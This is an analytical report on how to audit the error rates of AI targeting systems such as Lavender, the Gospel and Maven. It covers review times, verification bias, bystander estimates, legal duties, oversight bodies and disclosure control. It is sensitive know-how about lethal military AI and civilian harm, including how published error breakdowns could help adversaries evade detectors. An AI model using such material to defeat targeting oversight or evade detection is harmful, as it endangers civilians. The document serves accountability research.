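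A later Washington Post investigation (2024), based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, also describes Lavender as a scoring system but differs in its account of the reviews. It reports that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings, tunnels and other military sites, could take from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction fell from two to one. But the Post's sources also said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

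Kahn and colleagues base their doubts about the seconds-long decisions on the Post's reporting. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. The Post's account shows that not every check took 20 seconds, but it supports the claim that some checks were minimal. Practice may have varied between units and from week to week.

The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at any time and did nothing else, they could review 37,000 names in roughly two hours at 20 seconds each, 19 hours at three minutes each, or 77 days at five hours each. They could have given everyone on the list a three-minute review, but in the first weeks they could have given only a small part of the list five-hour reviews.

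Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the opposing accounts, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. A log of review times would settle much of the dispute.

The public figures for the Gospel measure output. The Post reports that the army credited it with helping to bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November 2023. A former chief of staff said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Neither figure shows how many targets were wrong.

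### What a 90% score leaves out

If the sample was random, its margin of error is easy to calculate. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

With a score of 90%, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points for a sample of 300 names and 2.6 for 500. With the smaller sample, the estimate is that roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. The check's other problems are more serious than sampling error.

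A more serious problem is who counted as a militant. Abraham first describes the result as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas, but later describes the other 10% as people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people checking the sample used the term as loosely, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. Suppose they accepted 270 of 300 names, but 30 of the accepted names belonged to police officers and civil defence workers who were not fighters. Precision would be 90% by the checkers' definition but 80% for fighters.

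The threshold also changed. The senior officer told Abraham that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. People with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so a check made at one threshold doesn't apply to another. If 20,000 of the names had a precision of 90% and the 17,000 added later had a precision of 70%, 7,100 people would have been wrongly marked, compared with 3,700 if precision had been 90% for all of them. It is also unclear whether anyone chose 90% as the criterion in advance, or whether the system had failed earlier checks. Approving it the first time it reached 90% would have introduced the bias that Lewis and colleagues describe.

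The check covered people's identities, but a strike depends on more than that. Software linked each person to a phone and a home, and the senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a relative or a stranger. Abraham's sources also described attacks on houses whose intended target had left. These chances multiply. If 90% of names are right, 95% of phones are with the right person and that person is still at home 85% of the time, only 73% of strikes reach a militant. (The last two percentages are invented.)

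The officers also could not learn how many militants Lavender had missed, because they sampled only people it had marked. An elusion test would have required them to investigate people with scores below the threshold. The test might have shown, for example, that the software missed militants who behaved differently from those in its training data.

Errors can also cluster in particular groups. Abraham reports that Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a name with a militant. If one such group made up 4% of the list, or 1,480 people, and half of them were wrongly marked, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 people from the group, six of them errors. Those six would be easy to miss among 30 errors in the whole sample, yet 740 people on the list would be in danger for the same reason, and checking that each target is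 a man would not protect the men among them.

The margin is also wider if the officers picked whole lists instead of individual names. With 20 lists of 15 names and a correlation of 0.2 between errors on the same list, the formula used earlier for related intelligence reports shows that the 300 names are only as informative as about 79 names picked independently. The margin then grows from 3.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

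Finally, the score excludes everyone else in the building. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies making such assessments by category and says it assesses each target individually. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the person targeted and five civilian bystanders, and ten of those targeted are civilians. The strikes kill 510 civilians. Perfect identification would have prevented the ten mistaken strikes and 60 of the deaths, but not the other 450, so in such a campaign estimating bystanders accurately matters more than identifying targets accurately.

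Those estimates relied heavily on averages. According to +972 Magazine, software reduced a house's pre-war population by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had apparently left. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* found that the model depended mainly on phone use across a wider neighbourhood, with little surveillance of the building itself. A soldier told the Post that the method did not account for children without phones or for phones with flat batteries. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers Israeli Military’s Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) concluded that four of the army's digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

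An estimate that is correct on average can still be badly wrong for one house. If families gather in a few buildings for safety, most houses hold fewer people than estimated and a few hold many more. One of Abraham's sources described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to bystanders. To test this, an auditor could watch a random sample of houses and compare the number of people in each with the software's estimate.

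### Evidence that arrives afterwards

Later intelligence is often the best ground truth available. A sharper image, a captured document or an intercepted call may show what an object was or whom a person worked for. Auditors can use this intelligence to estimate recall even if it doesn't cover every target. If a radar survey independently finds 50 launchers and the imagery system had already found 27 of them, the estimated recall is 54%. That estimate is too high if radar and cameras both tend to find launchers in the open, and meaningless if operators pointed the radar at places the imagery system had flagged.

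Strike assessments are less reliable than they sound because they often establish only that a weapon hit the intended place. A missile can destroy the building on the target list even if that building is a school, as happened at Minab. According to +972 Magazine's sources, Israeli intelligence used to check whether an assassination had killed its target and how many civilians had died, partly by listening to bereaved relatives' phone calls. The sources said the army dropped this procedure in the Gaza war for people AI had marked as junior militants, and officers moved on to the next target after the air force reported whether the building had been hit.

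A report that a building was destroyed is the same whether the person targeted was a militant, a civilian or not there, so it could not have corrected the original 90% figure. The army reportedly did the full assessment only for strikes on senior commanders. This again creates verification bias, because officers had probably studied those targets more carefully beforehand. Assessing a random sample of all strikes would take far less work than assessing every strike, and would be more representative than assessing only the important ones.

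Reports from outside the military can reveal errors that nobody inside has noticed. In Kwik's hypothetical case of the chat tool that responds to urgent wording, a non-governmental organisation discovers the civilian deaths after a month. Kwik argues that armed forces should include such findings in their reviews of a system while it is in use, even if nobody could have predicted the first failure.

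Official and independent counts can differ greatly. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq and reported in The New York Times Magazine in 2017 that one in five of the strikes they traced to the US-led coalition had killed a civilian. The coalition's figures implied about one in 157. The sites were not a random sample of the country, but that could hardly explain a 31-fold difference. Reporters on the ground can find out who was inside a building, which officers can't see on aerial video, but they don't have access to the intelligence about who the target was.

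In Gaza, even the death toll is disputed. The Post reported that the health ministry there had counted 45,000 deaths by December 2024, more than half of them women and children. The ministry doesn't separate civilians from fighters. The IDF calls its data inconsistent, although Abraham writes that the army has relied on it almost exclusively. Even an agreed toll would not give an error rate for Lavender or the Gospel, because it doesn't link each death to a strike and each strike to a recommendation. An auditor with access to strike records could match them by date and place to independent lists of the dead, and investigate the cases that appear in only one.

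### From the test range to the field

The few published accuracy figures for military detectors suggest that accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When it was given pictures of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

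These figures are too old to show how accurate Maven is in 2026, because developers have since retrained the models and computer vision has improved. Even the Bloomberg figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many pictures contained tanks and how often each side mistook something else for a tank.

Part of the drop in precision from test to field may reflect lower prevalence. The launcher detector's precision would be 99% on a test set in which half of the pictures contain a launcher, compared with 24% in the field. Suppliers should report recall and the false-positive rate separately, along with the test conditions. An auditor can then calculate the precision expected in the field and investigate if the actual results are worse.

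### Human and machine errors

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that anyone can properly compare the mistakes of people and military AI, though the technology's supporters often say it makes fewer. Bo, a specialist in international law, is replying to Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than people because they lack human emotions and biases. Bo writes that in practice people choose and label the training data and set the rules, while the software influences what later users decide. There are also hardly any statistics on human error in targeting, and governments haven't agreed on how much error is tolerable. The 84% figure for tanks is a rare exception, but recognition scores like this one don't measure the judgement needed to decide whether an attack would be proportionate.

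Bo is right that a single mistake often can't be divided between person and machine. In the launcher example, software wrongly suggested 26 tiles and reviewers wrongly approved them. Either a better detector or better reviewers could have prevented all 26 errors, so assigning each a percentage of the blame makes no sense. Bo also discusses forced errors, which a person makes but earlier faults in the system made inevitable. An analyst who receives a high-confidence label and a blurred picture, with no time to look for a better picture, may make this kind of error.

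But an auditor can measure how the software changes reviewers' decisions by comparing those made with and without the boxes. This doesn't require working out who caused each error, and it provides the human benchmark that Bo finds missing, at least for this task.

Records of both a system's output and its users' decisions can also sometimes show where an individual error occurred. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

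The Israeli army, as the Post's sources describe it, could not have done this. One internal audit found that a language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been, yet reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew.

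## Who may inspect a secret system, and what must they be shown?

An auditor needs some authority over the people who run a secret system to sample its unshown tiles or plant test items in it. Several laws and policies require armed forces to verify their targets or test their own software, but the main ones don't require anyone outside the chain of command to count the software's errors in use. Such an audit therefore depends on which inspectors a country has and what they are allowed to see.

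### The duties in late 2026

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains two relevant rules. Article 57 obliges people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use. Britain, the Netherlands and Norway have ratified the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, although the US accepts a duty to take feasible precautions and reviews new weapons under its own directives.

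Article 57 applies whatever tools a planner uses. If an officer accepts flags from a detector with 24% precision when a sharper image is available, an auditor's figures could be evidence that the officer did not do everything feasible to verify the target. But the article does not require anyone to record how they verified a target.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision support. A map display does not itself injure anyone, and a definition broad enough to include it might also include weather forecasts. But the article covers methods as well as weapons, and software that nominates targets seems to be part of a method of attack. On this basis, Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the Pentagon to make legal review of such software compulsory. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should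 count as a weapon system in its own right. A sensible test might be whether the software's output names a particular target, which would include target nominations and exclude weather forecasts.

The American rules have a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012 and was reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out potential targets to their operators, so a detector built into a missile system could be covered. Maven is a separate platform that does not fire weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive as leaving out systems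 that only analyse intelligence or recommend targets. Even for the weapons the directive covers, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the reviews.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. An auditor will therefore have to establish which version was in force on the day of a strike. Tan (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and his question covered targeting recommendations.

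The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance included a framework that required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year, assess the risks and test the systems in realistic conditions. The new memorandum requires a replacement governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and standard testing methods within 120 days.

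*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum gives only lip service to constitutional rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a more cautious stance. The memorandum's text gives some support to both views. It requires testing for reliability, but the military and intelligence agencies write the testing methods, and the White House reviews them before publication "where appropriate". Its accountability section makes commanders responsible for protecting free speech and Americans' privacy but does not mention mistaken strikes on foreigners.

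Congress sets Pentagon policy in an annual defence authorisation act. According to Omar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), the 2025 act requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act amended that requirement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that section 1533 of the 2026 act provides for a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

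Several proposals in 2026 went further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House draft of the next act that would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports on provisions that would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari's amendment (Ansari, 2026) would be the most useful to an auditor because it calls for an unclassified report on AI tools' false positives and false negatives.

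A separate bill would require human approval of lethal force and make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The verification rule is a good one against hallucinated or mistranslated evidence, but it might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated database entry that listed the building as military was a non-AI source. The rule would also need to specify how recent the source must be.

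The British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, *JSP 936* (2024), covers AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice. It requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. But it is an internal policy, and the ministry checks its own compliance.

The military exemption in the European Union's AI Act depends on how a system is used, so if a supplier also sells its launcher detector to border police, the Act can apply to the police's use of it. The military version remains a matter for national law.

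### The Pentagon's purchasing rules

Even where a policy calls for human oversight, someone has to turn that policy into a requirement a contractor can meet. Lugo and Davis studied the imaginary purchase of a program called Targeting AI, which combines optical imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They compared it with an ordinary flight-planning program and rated the Pentagon's rules for buying software in five areas as "explicit", "partial" or "absent". "Partial" means that relevant guidance exists but isn't specific enough for different offices to apply consistently.

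Only testing was rated explicit, and only when the core rules were combined with supplementary guidance. The other four areas, including human oversight, were rated partial. The Pentagon has published many principles on accountability and human control, but its purchasing rules don't require an oversight plan or a review before development begins to confirm that an operator will be able to override the system. For the flight planner, the ordinary rules were generally sufficient, because a person can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather.

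One researcher, who had worked in defence purchasing, assigned all the ratings, so another expert might have given different ones. The study also examined documents rather than real programs, where a conscientious office could fill every gap itself.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Some of the projects identify targets or process surveillance. Four officials said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. The survey also covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Even if GAO had picked them at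 random, four out of ten would be compatible with misaligned requirements in anywhere from 12% to 74% of all projects.

### The inspectors

The table compares the bodies that might audit a targeting system.

| Inspector | Access | Independence | Technical staff | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders' own staff | Immediate, within their own command | None | Operators and contractors' engineers | Only with the command's permission |
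| Pentagon inspector general | Very broad, but the defence secretary can block audits of intelligence or sensitive operations | The president can dismiss the inspector | Mostly auditors and investigators | Public reports, often with redactions |
| Pentagon operational testing office | Test plans and results | Reports to the defence secretary and Congress | Expert, but much reduced | Annual report, with sensitive results held back |
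| GAO | Broad, but weaker for intelligence | Works for Congress | Auditors, engineers and scientists | Public reports and classified versions |
| Congressional committees | Secret briefings and documents, often after negotiation | Separate from the military, but partisan | Few | Can publish, but rarely release secrets against the president's wishes |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Legal right to information about surveillance | A senior judge | Inspectors and a technology panel | Annual report, from which the prime minister can remove passages |
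| Dutch intelligence review committee (CTIVD) | Direct access to the intelligence services' systems | Independent of the services | Lawyers, researchers and IT specialists | Public reports with secret annexes |
| Norway's EOS Committee | Searches the services' systems itself | Elected by parliament | Has a technology unit | Unclassified reports to parliament |

The three European bodies have the access a targeting audit would need, but their legal remits concern intelligence and surveillance. The Dutch and Norwegian committees oversee military intelligence, so they could examine how an analyst produced a nomination. They would probably exceed their remit if they followed the nomination to a commander and a strike. Norway's committee also normally excludes people who live outside Norway, even though they are the people a Norwegian strike would be most likely to hit.

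In the United States, the inspectors with authority over strikes have been losing staff. In May 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. Its oversight list that year contained 173 weapon programmes, according to Legis1, or nearly four per person. GAO found that the cuts had removed many of the officers who assess individual programmes, and that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continued.

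The Pentagon also planned in 2025 to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had established to help the military learn from civilian harm. Specialists in civilian harm compare strike records with reports from the ground. Without them, an auditor loses one of the few sources of ground truth independent of the people who chose the target.

Oversight inside the Pentagon's AI organisation is limited. NPR reports that its Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief reported directly to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains that the department then moved the post under its research and engineering chief to "drive AI adoption". An office responsible for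 spreading the use of AI can still test it honestly, but it has a reason to want good results.

Inspectors general are less exposed to that pressure, but the president can still remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's. GAO is safer because it works for Congress, but it can't sue to obtain certain foreign-intelligence records, so an agency may succeed in withholding them.

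Committees can examine a secret programme in depth if they have enough time. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee read more than six million pages for their study of the CIA's detention programme, and the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in 2014. The staff read the documents on a computer network that the CIA provided, and the agency's inspector general later found that CIA employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files there. An auditor of a targeting system should therefore have a secure workspace that the audited organisation doesn't control.

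### Secret work that inspectors have audited

Inspectors have for years audited secret decisions about the US terrorist watchlist and surveillance and published the results, which counters a possible military objection that this cannot be done. In the table, a wiretap application is a request to the secret US court that authorises surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. Section 702 is a US law that allows agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.

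| Subject | What was checked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist records (2007) | 105 records that had already passed a quality review | 38% still had errors or inconsistencies |
| Watchlist nominations (2009) | 216 terrorism investigations | In 32, the FBI had failed to nominate a suspect as its policy required |
| Wiretap applications (2020) | 25 applications and their supporting files | All 25 had apparent errors or poorly supported facts, about 20 each on average |
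| FBI searches of Section 702 data (2020–22) | Searches before and after new safeguards | Compliance rose from 82% to 96% |
| British requests for phone and internet records (2015) | Errors reported among 761,702 items of data | 1,199 errors, 23 of them serious |
| Dutch automated open-source tools (2022) | The tools, their sources and the legal safeguards | Too few safeguards (the review gave no error rate) |

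The Justice Department inspector general's watchlist audits come closest to an audit of target nominations. The *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007) rechecked 105 records that staff had supposedly already corrected and found errors in 38% of them. If the records were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, easily small enough to show that the quality review was not working.

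The 2009 audit of the FBI's nominations also looked for people missing from the watchlist, which was possible because the auditors started from the FBI's investigation files instead of the list. They also found that the FBI had failed to remove the suspect in 8% of the closed cases they reviewed, and had removed the suspect late in 72%. Auditors could check a target database for outdated entries in the same way, by starting from a list of buildings known to have changed use and counting how many the database still lists as military.

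FBI agents must keep a file containing a document to support each factual statement in a wiretap application. Auditors chose 29 applications from eight field offices and compared the statements with the files, which they could do without knowing who was really a spy. Four files could not be found, and all 25 of the other applications had problems. The auditors selected the applications by judgement, so the result doesn't give an error rate for all applications, but bad luck is unlikely to explain problems in all 25. Target nominations could be checked the same way if each one listed its sources.

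The number of errors depended heavily on what counted as one. The Justice Department and the FBI later did their own review of the 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court, four of which they considered material. An official could truthfully describe much the same files as having 20 problems each or four serious problems in total. For target nominations, someone independent should define a material error before the audit starts, perhaps as one that would have changed the decision to strike if the officer had known about it.

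Section 702 compliance rates have a different weakness, because they measure whether staff followed a rule. A reviewer can complete every required step and still approve a fuel lorry as a missile launcher. A high rate can also leave many mistakes. In 2023 the surveillance court noted that recent FBI compliance was above 98%, but an earlier opinion, also released that year, had described about 278,000 improper searches. The FBI's internal auditors produced the 82% and 96% figures. The bureau's director closed their office in 2025 and moved its work elsewhere in the FBI, which he could not have done to an outside inspector.

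The British figures come from the Interception of Communications Commissioner, whose work the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has since taken over. They amount to about one error for every 635 items, and some serious errors led police to the homes of innocent people. But most reports came from the organisations that made the errors, so the count leaves out those that nobody noticed or admitted. MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had serious problems with how it stored and deleted data for years before it told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner in 2019. Self-reporting is useful and takes few resources, but inspectors also need to check a random sample to estimate how many errors go unreported.

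The Dutch oversight body CTIVD reviewed tools that search many open sources at once, including commercial and leaked data. It concluded that the general legal power the two intelligence services relied on gave too little protection for such intrusive searches. Because CTIVD can access the services' systems, it could also have people repeat a sample of searches by hand and count the tools' errors.

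### When the contractor has the records

An inspector with full legal power over a military command may still find that a company holds the log, the training data and the only copy of last year's model. The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena a contractor's documents, but a subpoena can't recover a model that the contractor has deleted.

NSPM-11 partly addresses this problem by requiring the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to keep the systems available in wartime, but the rule would also help auditors. If a supplier replaced the launcher detector on a Wednesday without notice, the week's recall of 54% would average the results of two different systems and might not be accurate for either. But the memorandum doesn't require companies to hand over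 logs or keep old versions. It also directs agencies to adopt the newest models quickly and from several vendors, which will give auditors more versions to track.

The contract has to settle the rest before anyone signs it. For the launcher system, it should at least:

- send the full log to storage that the government controls, in a documented format;
- keep every version of the detector that contributed to a nomination, in a form that others can run;
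- allow independent auditors to test the system with their own images;
- give notice of each update, with test results for the old and new versions on the same images;
- prevent the supplier from vetoing publication of error rates.

Suppliers can fairly object to some of this, because a runnable model could reveal trade secrets to a competitor. To protect those secrets, the auditor can run the model on a government computer and take away only the scores. The researchers who studied Epic's sepsis model likewise used its scores without seeing its formula.

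A 2025 White House budget office memo on AI purchasing already recommends some suitable terms: test data that the agency controls, independent evaluation, and the ability to return to an earlier version. Lugo and Davis count these as explicit support for their targeting program. That seems to overstate the memo's support, because it exempts national security systems, but the Pentagon could still copy the terms.

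Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require certification before a contract is awarded, with a standard document listing the training data, known failures and appropriate uses. Auditors could then compare that document with results in the field. The Pentagon would also need to share what it learns from each purchase. GAO found that the agencies it reviewed, including the Defense Department, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from buying AI.

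### Does outside review slow operations?

Hegseth argued in a January 2026 speech that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk to the United States than imperfect alignment, NPR reports. There is a serious case for this. A mobile launcher may fire or drive away while a committee deliberates, and the people who would have to explain the system to an inspector are often the ones running it. Giving more people access to a secret also makes a leak more likely.

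Some proposals would slow targeting down. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. The cycle has six phases, so if each review took 20 minutes, a target would need two hours. At the pace of the 2026 war with Iran, about 340 targets a day, this would occupy 85 people working eight-hour shifts. An armed force whose targeting cells once employed 2,000 people could staff this. A two-hour delay would do little harm when the target is a building, but could be far too long when it is a launcher.

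Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. At 340 targets a day, that would add less than half an hour in total. The delay might stop someone from pressing a button by reflex, but five seconds is too short to discover that a barracks has become a school. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

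Checking a random sample of targets after the strikes avoids most of the delay. If auditors picked ten of each day's 340 targets and spent three hours on each, the work would take about four people and hold up no attack. If one target in five was wrong, the first day's sample would have an 89% chance of containing at least one error. If one in 100 was wrong, auditors would need about a week to have an even chance of finding one. Over 38 days they would check 380 targets, enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points, provided they could establish what each target was.

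The sample can't help the people in a building that has already been hit, and it would probably miss a single disaster like the one in Minab. A force would therefore still need compulsory vetting of targets based on old intelligence.

Auditing a strike afterwards gives commanders an excuse to postpone the audit until the war is over. By then, the supplier may have replaced the software and the analysts may have moved to other posts. A fixed deadline would prevent this. US intelligence agencies already have up to 30 days to add the sources to an intelligence product they issued in a crisis, and the same limit could apply to giving an auditor the records of a strike.

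## What can be published without exposing sources?

An auditor who has counted a secret system's errors still has to report them, and opponents can read anything published. In the launcher example, even a short report could reveal several things to them.

A published audit report can confirm that a source exists. Publishing the correction to the fuel lorry's record, for example, would reveal that a better camera had photographed the same spot. The report could also show where the satellites rarely look and what hides a launcher from the software. Its dates could reveal how long review takes. The satellite photographed the lorry on 3 March, and the reviewer saw the image six days later. If that delay is typical, a crew that moves its launcher every five days will usually have left before a reviewer sees the image.

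Breaking the error rate down makes it far more useful to an opponent:

| Where the launchers were | Launchers | Found | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open ground | 240 | 180 | 75% |
| Under trees | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| Under netting | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| Total | 400 | 216 | 54% |

An opponent who read this table and put all 400 launchers under netting would cut the number found from 216 to about 13. If only the bottom row were published, the opponent would not learn what to change, but the public would not learn much either. A recall of 54% could come from a system that finds about half the launchers everywhere or from one that is almost useless against netting. The 26 wrong approvals could be scattered across the country or all be in one town.

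The FBI has argued that even plain counts reveal too much. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), Twitter wanted to publish the number of secret national security demands for users' data it had received in the second half of 2013. Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official, told the court that changes in the count would show whether investigators were focusing on the platform. If other companies published similar figures, adversaries could work out which services to avoid and which to use. The judges of the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, read the classified evidence and sided with the FBI, although the counts were by then more than nine years old. EFF, a digital rights group, called the ruling a new low in judges' deference to secrecy.

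The FBI's reasoning is sound up to a point, since a count for one platform is already a breakdown of the national total. But nearly any figure reveals something, so the same reasoning could justify publishing nothing. A better test is to ask what an opponent could do differently after reading the figure.

### Taking detail out

The tools for protecting a report can be ranked roughly by how much information they remove, and an auditor can combine them.

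The mildest option is to write separate classified and public versions, which is easier if the writer plans for it from the start. SIGAR, the US watchdog for spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction, had published open quarterly reports since 2008. In January 2015 it had to move much of its data on Afghan forces into a classified annex because the military had newly classified it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Govt Backtracks on Classifying Afghanistan Data* (2015), the military explained that much of the data could have been released by itself, but staff had combined it with secret data, so everything went into the annex. After public criticism, staff separated the two sets.

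A tear line divides the secret part of an intelligence report from text written for more readers. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* says this text should give the substance of the report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operational details. For example, an auditor might write above the line that a particular satellite had photographed tile 148812 again on 14 March and shown the vehicle to be a fuel lorry. The text below the line would say only that later intelligence had shown an approved "launcher" to be a fuel lorry.

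The directive requires the two texts to be consistent, so an agency can't call a system reliable below the line and unreliable above it. An agency that refuses a request for text below the line must give its reasons, normally within seven days, and the requester can appeal. Agencies must also tell readers when their view of a source's credibility changes. These would all be good rules for audits, but ODNI lists eight categories of information that agencies may leave out. One is anything from a secret compartment, which could cover most of what a targeting system uses.

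Publishing a count as a range hides the exact number. Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets companies publish the number of secret demands for data they receive, but only in set ranges. A company that separates the demands by type must use ranges of 1,000 or 500. A company that gives one combined total can use ranges of 250, or of 100 if it reports yearly and waits at least a year. The lowest range always starts at zero (0–99, for example), so a company that received no demands can't say so, and an adversary can't learn that a service is free of surveillance.

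The width of a published range has to suit the size of the count. If the auditor of the launcher system reported its 26 wrong approvals as "0–99", anything from none to 41% of the 242 approvals could be wrong. A range of 20–29 narrows this to 8–12%, which is precise enough to judge the system by, but one successful decoy would usually leave the range unchanged.

Suppression leaves out particular cells of a table. Statistical offices use it for cells that describe only a few people. Ten is a common minimum, although Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, calls the choice of threshold an unsolved problem. The rule works badly for a targeting system. In this table, four teams reviewed the launcher tiles, and each covered one region:

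| Team | Approved | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| B | 66 | 4 | 6% |
| C | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| D | 41 | 14 | 34% |
| Total | 242 | 26 | 11% |

A minimum cell size of ten would hide the errors of teams A, B and C but reveal those of team D. An opponent would most like to know about team D's errors, because they suggest that decoys work in that team's region. An auditor should therefore suppress cells according to what they reveal, whatever their size.

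Delay works well for secrets that expire. A launcher's position may be useless within days, but a detector's weakness against netting lasts until developers fix it, and an informant may be in danger for life. It would make sense to release figures on a weakness when the force retires that version, with a final deadline in case it never does. New capabilities need more time. Under the U.S. Code, if a company receives its first order for a new platform, its more detailed reports must leave that order out for 540 days. A new type of sensor could have a similar grace period.

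Aggregation removes the breakdown altogether. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51* gives one public figure for the national intelligence budget requested for 2026, $81.9 billion, and has a classified annex. An audit could combine regions, months or whole systems, but combining systems can hide a serious fault. If the force also had a lorry detector that found 1,800 of 2,000 lorries, the two systems would have a combined recall of 84%, even though the force was missing almost half the launchers.

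### Subtracting one report from another

If an auditor hides team D's error count but publishes the total and the other three teams' counts, readers can work out the hidden number by subtraction (26 − 5 − 4 − 3 = 14). The auditor therefore has to hide at least one more cell, a step that Statistics Netherlands calls secondary suppression. If team C's count is also hidden, readers learn only that C and D made 17 errors between them.

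It is harder to notice the problem when the figures are in different publications. Suppose that the force publishes only the totals, 242 approvals and 26 errors. A month later, a press release about a training course mentions that the three teams that took it made 12 errors in 201 approvals. Anyone can then calculate the figures for the remaining team:

242 − 201 = 41 approvals

26 − 12 = 14 errors

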